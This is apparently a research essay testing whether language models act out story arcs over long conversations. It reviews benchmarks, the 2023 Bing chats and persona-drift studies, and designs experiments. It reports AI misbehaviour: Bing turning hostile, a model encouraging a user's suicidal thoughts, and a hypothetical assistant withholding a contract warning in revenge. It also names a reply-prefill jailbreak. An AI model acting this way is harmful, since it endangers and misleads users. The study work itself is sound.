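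This defense works only if the model forgets the earlier part of the conversation, so it doesn't support the idea that the model follows the whole story. Another objection is that authors usually leave clues before a twist, so a model that knows how stories work should find a twist less likely after a long stretch without clues.

Nardo's evidence from real conversations came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. In conversations from a published list of its bad behavior, the chatbot turned rude or rebellious and never became polite again. But people had collected these conversations because they went badly, and a model that only matched the tone of the last few messages would also stay rude.

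### Three versions of the account

Story-arc accounts differ in how much of the conversation they require a model to track.

| Version | What the model has to track | How an early event can affect a late reply |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-arc | What happened, in what order and why, what remains unresolved, and what ending would fit | Directly, through its place in the story |
| Running-state | The genre, the characters' roles and the stage of the story | By changing the genre, roles or stage |
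| Local | Recent turns, and what usually follows turns like them | Only through traces in recent turns |

Nardo's account is closest to the running-state version. The example about Bob involves how the novel ends, as in the whole-arc version, but the reader predicts the revolt from a few lines on the first page, using only the apparent genre and Bob's role in it. Similarly, Nardo argues that, given a prompt in which Jane has an IQ of 9,000, a model will treat the text as fiction and have her make silly errors, because supposed geniuses in bad fiction often do.

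Marks and colleagues don't specify what a model would need to track for narrative agency. A gradual corruption like the one in *Breaking Bad* would require the model to track, at least roughly, how far the corruption had gone, which is also a running state. The whole-arc version is the most ambitious of the three, but neither text develops it.

Marks and colleagues also describe a behavior that the local version is enough to explain. A common way to get a model to answer a harmful request is to write the start of its reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you". The model then tends to keep helping, because a refusal would not fit what it has apparently just said.

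The whole-arc and running-state versions also assume that the model treats the conversation as a story. This is plausible for a role-playing game, but 80 turns about a spreadsheet look more like a technical support log than a novel, and such logs usually end with the problem solved. If the model tracks genre, it should predict a similarly uneventful ending for the spreadsheet conversation. Nardo's reasoning about Jane implies that dramatic turns should become more common as a conversation looks more like fiction. Researchers could test this by varying only the style of the early turns.

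A change in behavior over a long conversation doesn't by itself establish any of this. Marks and colleagues describe another possibility, in which training teaches a model to switch between characters until it finds one that keeps the user engaged. The assistant's behavior would then change over time without the model representing a story.

### From understanding books to behavior

The book tests seem to count against story-arc accounts, because a model that fails to connect distant events has little basis for using them to guide what it writes. In NoCha, for example, the commercial models of 2024 got most of the whole-book pairs wrong. This is a reasonable argument against the whole-arc version, at least for those models, but it has several weaknesses.

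Judging a statement differs from predicting the next words. In the stories about Mary the vegetarian, an earlier fact affected the models' predictions even when it barely affected their judgments. A test of judgment could therefore miss the kind of influence that story-arc accounts describe.

A story could also guide a model's responses even if the model has misunderstood it. A writer who confuses two characters from the first act can still write a last act in which an old debt is repaid to the wrong person. Poor comprehension should therefore lead to endings that fit badly, rather than to no story at all.

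Conversations are also much shorter than novels. At 250 tokens per turn, an 80-turn conversation is 20,000 tokens, about 15% of a typical novel. This makes the whole-arc version more plausible, though perhaps less than it seems, because most models in the plot-hole study did poorly even on stories of a few pages. But finding plot holes is unusually hard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with SagaScale's full novels. A current model can therefore probably recall most of what happened in a 20,000-token conversation, though it may not use those events to decide what should happen next.

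Finally, a conversation can have the shape of a story without anyone tracking the story. Suppose two people argue, and each reply is slightly sharper than the one before, until one of them walks out. A reader of the transcript would see a clear arc, but to write each reply, each person needed only the previous message and a general idea of how arguments go. A model that failed every test of whole-book understanding could still produce such an arc.

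The book results are therefore the strongest evidence against the whole-arc version. They are much weaker evidence against the running-state version, which requires only a rough outline of the kind that even small models can write piece by piece, and they are almost no evidence against the local version.

### Predicting the next chapter

A test of prediction would be more relevant than a test of judgment. *CHAPTERBREAK* (Sun, Thai and Iyyer, 2022) provides one. A model reads up to 8,000 tokens of a story, stopping at the end of a chapter, and then gets six possible openings for the next chapter, each 128 tokens long. One is the real opening. The others come from later chapters of the same work, so they often mention the same people and places.

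Models don't have to answer a question about the story. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each opening by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(opening | story so far) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₂₈

Each p is the probability the model gives to one token, given the story so far and the earlier tokens of the opening. The model is right if it gives the real opening the highest probability. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

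The test has 241 chapter breaks from books published before 1919 and 7,355 from fan fiction. The first five models in the table predict text one token at a time. The last, SuffixLM, is a small model that Sun and colleagues trained to recognize which segment comes next. GPT-3's scores are from 200 of the test's examples, drawn from both collections.

| Model | Most tokens read | Older books (%) | Fan fiction (%) |
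|---|---|---|---|
| Local Transformer | 8,000 | 25 | 24 |
| Routing Transformer | 8,000 | 22 | 24 |
| BigBird | 4,000 | 27 | 26 |
| GPT-2 | 1,000 | 23 | 24 |
| GPT-3 | 2,000 | 36 | 28 |
| SuffixLM | 10,000 | 52 | 41 |

The models that could read 8,000 tokens did no better than GPT-2, which could read only about 1,000. When Sun and colleagues gave the models longer stretches of story, some barely improved and others improved modestly. These models evidently made little use of earlier events, even though SuffixLM's results show that the earlier text contained useful information. On fan fiction, SuffixLM's accuracy rose from 31% with the last 256 tokens to 46% with 8,000. (The 46% seems to come from a version with extra training on fan fiction, which would explain why it is higher than the figure in the table.)

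By the same figures, about half of SuffixLM's advantage over guessing came from the last 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. This isn't surprising, because many chapters continue from the one before. In a sample of 300 chapter breaks from the fan fiction, 62% of the new chapters began within a day of the previous one, and 64% kept the same main character or point of view.

Even the researchers' own example may not require reading much of the book. A chapter of Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* ends with Billy Pilgrim traveling back to the night in 1967 when aliens kidnapped him. The next chapter opens with Billy, who is 44, unable to sleep on the night of his daughter's wedding. A much earlier passage gives his age in 1967 as 44, which connects the two scenes. But the sentence just before this opening also mentions a night, and a reader could choose the right opening from that alone.

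Ordinary points in a story depend even less on distant events. Sun and colleagues ran similar tests in which the text continued with a line of dialogue or with a phrase such as "because". Given 256 tokens of preceding text, SuffixLM chose the correct continuation more than 80% of the time, and longer passages helped only slightly. A turn in a conversation is probably more like a line of dialogue than the opening of a chapter, since it usually responds to what the other person has just said. If so, the local version could account for most turns, and a longer arc would matter mainly where the conversation changes direction.

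ChapterBreak is too old to show much about current models. GPT-3, the best of the general models in the table, could read only about 2,000 tokens, and its lead over the others suggests scores were likely to rise. Nobody measured how well people do, and writers sometimes mean a new chapter to surprise readers, so a perfect score may be impossible. ChapterBreak's passages are also too short to test the whole-arc version properly, because the fan fiction averages 42,000 words, or about 56,000 tokens. The method is still useful because it measures what a model predicts will happen without requiring it to explain the story.

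### A betrayal at turn 5

A similar experiment on conversations could separate the three versions. Suppose a user and an assistant have a conversation of 80 turns, each consisting of a message and a reply. At turn 5, the user admits that he lied to the assistant about the purpose of its work. At turn 30, the assistant catches a mistake that would have cost him a lot of money. The rest is routine until turn 80, when the user asks the assistant to check a contract before he signs it. The contract contains an expensive error. In a revenge story, the betrayed helper would keep quiet about the error.

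The researchers keep the last ten turns before the final reply identical and make sure those turns don't mention the lie. They then change the earlier conversation and measure how often the assistant fails to point out the error.

| Change to the earlier turns | Whole-arc version | Running-state version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the lie with a harmless message | Fewer failures | Fewer failures, if the lie had made the assistant a "betrayed helper" | No change |
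| Move the lie to turn 60 | More failures, because the user now betrays someone who has saved him money | Little change, because the roles and the stage of the story are the same | No change |
| Replace turns 1 to 70 with a summary of only the genre, roles and stage | A change, because the events and their order are gone | Little change | No change |

Replacing the lie tests the local version against the other two. Moving it is a better test of the whole-arc version, because the same events make a different story in a different order. If the lie comes at turn 5, the assistant goes on to help a man who has wronged it, which suggests forgiveness. If it comes at turn 60, the man betrays an assistant that has helped him. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because a running state might also reflect how recently the man lied. A second summary that recounts the events in order would help. If behavior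 changes with the bare summary but not with the fuller one, the events themselves probably matter.

Keeping the last ten turns fixed is essential. In a live conversation, the lie might make the assistant's next reply a little colder, the user might then respond less warmly, and the change in tone could last until the end. In that case, the local version would also predict that removing the lie changes the final reply. For the same reason, the researchers would need to write turns 6 to 70 so that they show no reaction to the lie.

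An assistant that remembers the lie might sensibly become more careful with the user, for instance by asking more questions about the contract, without acting out a revenge story. Only failing to mention an obvious error would suggest revenge, so the researchers should record both kinds of response.

If removing the lie makes no difference, the assistant may have lost track of it, since more than 16,000 tokens separate turn 5 from the start of the last ten turns. The researchers could check this by asking the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the user had ever lied to it. If the model answers correctly but behaves the same with or without the lie, it understands the earlier event but doesn't act on it. The book tests measure only understanding, so they can't show whether a model acts on what it understands.

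The assistant might also point out the error almost every time, whatever happened earlier. Even if it failed in 20% of conversations with the lie and 10% without it, the researchers would need about 200 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A more sensitive measure would borrow ChapterBreak's method and compare how probable the model finds two prepared replies, one that approves the contract and one that reports the error:

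score = log P(approves | conversation) − log P(reports | conversation)

A higher score means the model leans more toward letting the user sign. Earlier turns can raise or lower the score even if the assistant would report the error every time.

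## How models behave over long conversations

Studies of long conversations usually measure whether a model solves a task, follows an instruction or stays in character. The main ones don't set out to test for a story arc, but their results are still relevant. A model that behaves differently late in a conversation may be following a story arc, but it may also have lost early information or be reacting to the last few turns.

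### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks normally given to models in one message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one math problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in separate messages.

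The researchers gave 15 models 600 such tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran each task ten times. On average, scores were 39% lower than when the models received the whole task at once. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on math and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message, so the rewording of the tasks doesn't explain the drop.

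To separate lower ability from lower reliability, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

When models received a task in pieces instead of all at once, their aptitude, measured as their 90th-percentile score, fell by 16% on average. Their unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs on the same task, rose by 112%, and this gap averaged 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable, but their definitions make this conclusion more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole task, but in only two when it gets the task in pieces. Its 90th-percentile score is 100 in both cases, so its measured aptitude doesn't fall.

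Some of the drop seems to come from models losing early information. In one task, the user adds documents at each turn and the model updates a summary with citations. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second and third turns. Models cited the first turn's documents more often than those from the middle turns.

Lost information can't be the whole explanation, however. In another version, the user repeated all the pieces in one last message. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when it got the pieces in one message with no conversation before it. The last message contained everything the model needed, so something else in the conversation must have lowered its score.

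The model's own earlier answers are the likely cause of these failures. On programming and math, the average score was 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Later attempts also grew longer, apparently because the model kept building on guesses that the user's new information had made obsolete. Harder problems might also lead the model to guess earlier, so the timing alone doesn't prove that early guesses caused the failures.

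This behavior doesn't look much like a story arc. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the same trouble even when tasks were split into only two pieces, and a two-turn conversation is too short for much of a story to develop.

The problem persists in newer models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models, and all of them did worse when the task came in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, lost 13.7 points on average, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, lost 16.4. These losses can't be compared directly with the original study's, because GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in the new test and about 28 in the old one. In the new test, Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

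### Memory for earlier sessions

A model can't act on an early event that it no longer has access to, so tests of memory set a limit on what a story arc could draw on. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether chat assistants remember what a user told them in earlier sessions. Its standard version has 500 questions, and for each one the model gets a history of about 115,000 tokens spread over 30 to 40 sessions, as *RecMem* (2026) describes. That is nearly the length of a typical novel. *SGMem* (2025) gives the number of questions of each type:

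| Type of question | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | 70 | Recall a detail that the user mentioned |
| Single session, assistant | 56 | Recall something the assistant said |
| Single session, preference | 30 | Use what it knows about the user in a reply |
| Multi-session | 133 | Combine information from several sessions |
| Knowledge update | 78 | Give the current answer after a fact has changed |
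| Temporal reasoning | 133 | Work out when things happened or in what order |

*LongMemEval* reports that both commercial assistants and models with long context windows did substantially worse with these long histories. The overall score is weak evidence about story-arc accounts because some questions, such as what degree the user graduated with, concern local facts and resemble a needle test. The multi-session and temporal questions, which make up just over half of the set, come closer to what the whole-arc version requires. Because they only ask for an answer, even these questions don't measure whether the remembered events affect the assistant's behavior.

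### Assigned roles that fade

Developers often start a conversation with a *system prompt*, which contains instructions for how the model should behave throughout. Because the system prompt comes first, it provides a simple test of how long early information continues to influence the model.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, keeps following its system prompt during a conversation. The researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other with different system prompts. One might have to reply in French while the other had to sound joyful. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program checked whether the reply was still in French. In 200 conversations, the model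 followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

The researchers suspected that the model was paying less attention to the system prompt. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the prompt stayed about level during each reply but dropped from one reply to the next. They treat this drop as a hypothesized cause, because attention to the prompt and adherence to it could decline together without one causing the other. Increasing the attention on the prompt helped the model follow it, which gives the hypothesis some support.

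Later studies also found that early instructions lose influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Robinette and colleagues found the same pattern in several kinds of model that year. In the most informative follow-up, *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues told seven models to play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat for more than 100 rounds. The longest conversation for each model ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, well within its context window. On average, the characters faded and the models behaved more as they do without a role.

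The fading was stronger when the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when they interviewed the character. Interview questions probably act as reminders of the role, which suggests that recent turns also matter.

These results are evidence against a plot being the cause. The user's messages were unconnected questions, and the researchers ran each conversation twice with the questions in a different order, so there was no developing story to follow. The models also changed in the opposite direction from Nardo's conjecture, in which an obedient assistant eventually rebels. Models playing characters at first answered harmful requests more often than models with no role, but over time they refused more of them and ended up close to the ordinary assistant.

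Drift doesn't always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models departed from the expected behavior in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. The departure leveled off, and reminders could change the level where it settled. A story building toward a climax would look different, but averaging many conversations can hide a climax that is visible in each one. If each conversation changed suddenly at a different turn, the average would still rise smoothly and flatten out once most of them had changed.

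### Drifting away from the assistant

A model with no assigned role can also move away from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and calculated the average activity for each role. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average role to the model's ordinary assistant behavior. A reply's position along it indicates how much the model is acting as an assistant.

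Three other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's nature. Messages that disclosed vulnerable feelings or pressed the model to reflect on itself led to the replies furthest from that position, while practical requests kept the model near it.

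In one case, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A reader might well see a tragic story arc in that transcript.

Lu and colleagues also turned each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a statistical model to predict the position of the next reply from those numbers. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

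This favors the local version, but not conclusively. Lu and colleagues seem to have combined all four subjects in one analysis. Messages about grief differ from messages about code, and the average positions for the two subjects also differ, so a message could predict the position just because it indicates the subject. They also point out that each user message depends on the conversation before it. A despairing message at turn 12 may be a reaction to everything since turn 1. Sending the same message at the end of different conversations would show how much the history adds.

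This kind of drift may also end in a state unrelated to plot. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relates the drift to the idea that a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most.

### Behavior that carries over from the last turn

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how much one reply affects the next. They gave models series of similar questions and recorded whether each reply was a refusal, a false answer or an attempt to please the user. For refusals, their measure is

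persistence = P(refuses | just refused) + P(answers | just answered)

Persistence is the probability that a model repeats a behavior it showed in its previous reply, plus the probability that it still avoids the behavior if it avoided it before. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. On one set of harmful requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after answering, so their persistence was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. False answers carried over much less, with a persistence of about 1.1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had values between 0.99 and 1.40 for false answers and attempts to please. The last reply had the strongest influence, and replies two or three turns back had less.

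However, similar questions tend to get similar answers even without any carryover. If two neighboring requests are both clearly dangerous, a model will probably refuse both. The researchers therefore also tested how Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question after different previous replies. The published persistence figures for this comparison were only 1.05 and 1.17 on the two sets of harmful requests, where the three models had originally averaged almost 1.6. The samples differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but similar questions probably explain much of the original effect. The remaining effect is strongest for the latest reply, which fits the local version.

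### Microsoft's long Bing chats

The best-known reports of assistants going wrong in long conversations come from February 2023, when Microsoft gave users access to a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft (2023) later said the chatbot ran on several technologies, including GPT-4. Users soon published strange and hostile replies from the chatbot, and Willison (2023) used one, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", as the headline of *Bing*. Conversations from this period were also Nardo's main evidence.

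After the new Bing's first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Thurrott's *Microsoft Acknowledges Feedback on its New Bing AI Chatbot* relates two explanations from Microsoft. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes answered in the user's tone.

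Microsoft's first explanation is that the model loses track of the conversation, and its second is that the model responds to recent turns. Neither involves a story, but Microsoft published no experiment to support them, and nobody can tell from a single transcript which explanation is right. In a conversation that turns hostile over 20 questions, the plot develops, the early messages recede and the user's tone sharpens at the same time. Both of Microsoft's explanations and the story-arc explanation predict a hostile ending, so seeing one isn't evidence for any of them over the others. If Bing used the standard version of GPT-4, which could take in only about 8,000 tokens at its launch in March 2023, early messages may even have dropped out completely, because search results took up some of that space. Nobody knows how many long chats ended quietly.

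Microsoft responded by limiting users to five questions per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023). If the limit made hostile replies rarer, that wouldn't show what caused them either, because a short session leaves less time for a plot to develop, less early text for the model to lose track of and fewer chances for the user and the model to provoke each other.

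### Changing the earlier part of a conversation

A better way to separate the explanations is to change early turns and keep later ones fixed. Several recent studies do part of this.

Li, Li and colleagues took finished conversations from their test, which gives the model a task in pieces. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. On tasks scored right or wrong, the edit fixed 51% of failed conversations and caused 15% of successful ones to fail. Replacements as long as the original replies gave almost the same result, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

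The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, and the effect barely depended on how far the reply was from the end. This suggests that early turns matter as much as recent ones.

There are two problems with reading it that way. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies, so an early edit could affect the final answer through the recent turns. Chance could also account for many of the improvements, because the researchers selected conversations that had failed and tried about six replacements in each. If every new attempt had a 10% chance of success regardless of the edit, at least one would succeed in

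1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

of conversations. That is close to the 48% of right-or-wrong tasks in which some replacement turned failure into success. Chance clearly plays some part. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, 17 didn't give the same kind of result every time.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) comes closest to the right design. Models revised a text in response to feedback, and some got stuck returning to earlier drafts. The study compared what a model did next when it saw the whole dialogue and when it saw only the current draft and feedback. In one set of comparisons, removing the earlier dialogue made Llama 42 percentage points more likely to break out of the loop, and GLM 49 points more likely. On other tasks, the effect ranged from −61 to +36 points, depending on the model and task. Removing the earlier dialogue had a much less reliable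 effect on the share of texts that eventually met the requirements.

The latest exchange was identical in both conditions, so earlier history evidently can influence the model. But a model that sees the same draft several times may repeat it simply because it is continuing a repetitive pattern. Removing the dialogue also removes the second-to-last exchange, so the influence may still come from recent text.

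Researchers have studied the order of turns less. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), rearranging the turns of artificial dialogues changed 8.5% to 18.5% of answers from two Gemini models. This result appears in an appendix because the dialogue tests used different kinds of scoring. The questions were also about facts, so the order should not affect the answers, whereas reordering a story can change what its events mean. *Lost with a Map* (2026) instead keeps the early turns the same and changes only the user's last instruction. That instruction determines whether an earlier request still applies, so the design tests whether the model can reinterpret an old message in light of a new one.

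No published study seems to have varied the early turns of a conversation, kept a long stretch of later turns fixed, and then measured how the assistant treats the user.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Such an experiment could build on the example of the user who lies at turn 5, but it should use many stories, since the details of a single story could determine the result. Each story would have 80 turns. The user would wrong the assistant at turn 10, and the assistant would do the user a favor at turn 20. The last ten turns would be routine and mention neither event. At the end, the assistant could either warn the user about a serious problem or say nothing.

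The model under test would write the assistant's replies, so the transcript wouldn't read as if another model had written it. The researchers would generate these replies once and then keep them fixed. The measure is again the log probability the model assigns to a prepared reply that ignores the problem, minus the log probability it assigns to one that gives the warning.

The most useful comparison is between frozen and rewritten replies. With everything after the wrong frozen, removing the wrong shows its direct effect on the final reply. If the model instead rewrites its later replies, as in the study by Li, Li and colleagues, the result also includes any influence that passes through them:

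relayed effect = total effect − direct effect

An event that makes each reply slightly colder than the one before would have a relayed effect but no direct one.

| Change | Whole-arc version | Running-state version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the wrong, later replies frozen | The model leans more toward warning | The same, if the wrong had changed the assistant's role | No change |
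| Remove the wrong, later replies rewritten | More toward warning | More toward warning | Possibly more toward warning |
| Put the favor at turn 10 and the wrong at turn 20, replies frozen | A change, because the wrong now repays a favor | Little change | No change |
| Move both events ten turns later, in the original order, replies frozen | Little change | Little change | No change |
| Retell the early events in the style of a support log, replies frozen | The wrong matters less | The wrong matters less | No change |

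The third and fourth rows both put the wrong at turn 20, so how recently it happened can't explain any difference between them. Only the whole-arc version clearly predicts a difference.

The local version predicts no change in any row with frozen replies. A model that can no longer recall the early turns would give the same results, so this experiment also needs the separate check of whether the model can recall what the user did.

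The number of stories needed depends on how much the effect varies between them. With n stories and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval around the average effect is about ±1.96 × s/√n. For 100 stories and a standard deviation of 1, that is about ±0.2, which is enough to detect a change of roughly 22% in the odds of letting the problem pass. For models whose developers don't reveal probabilities, the researchers would have to count warnings over many runs. They should then also rerun the unedited conversations, because some replies will change between runs even without an edit.
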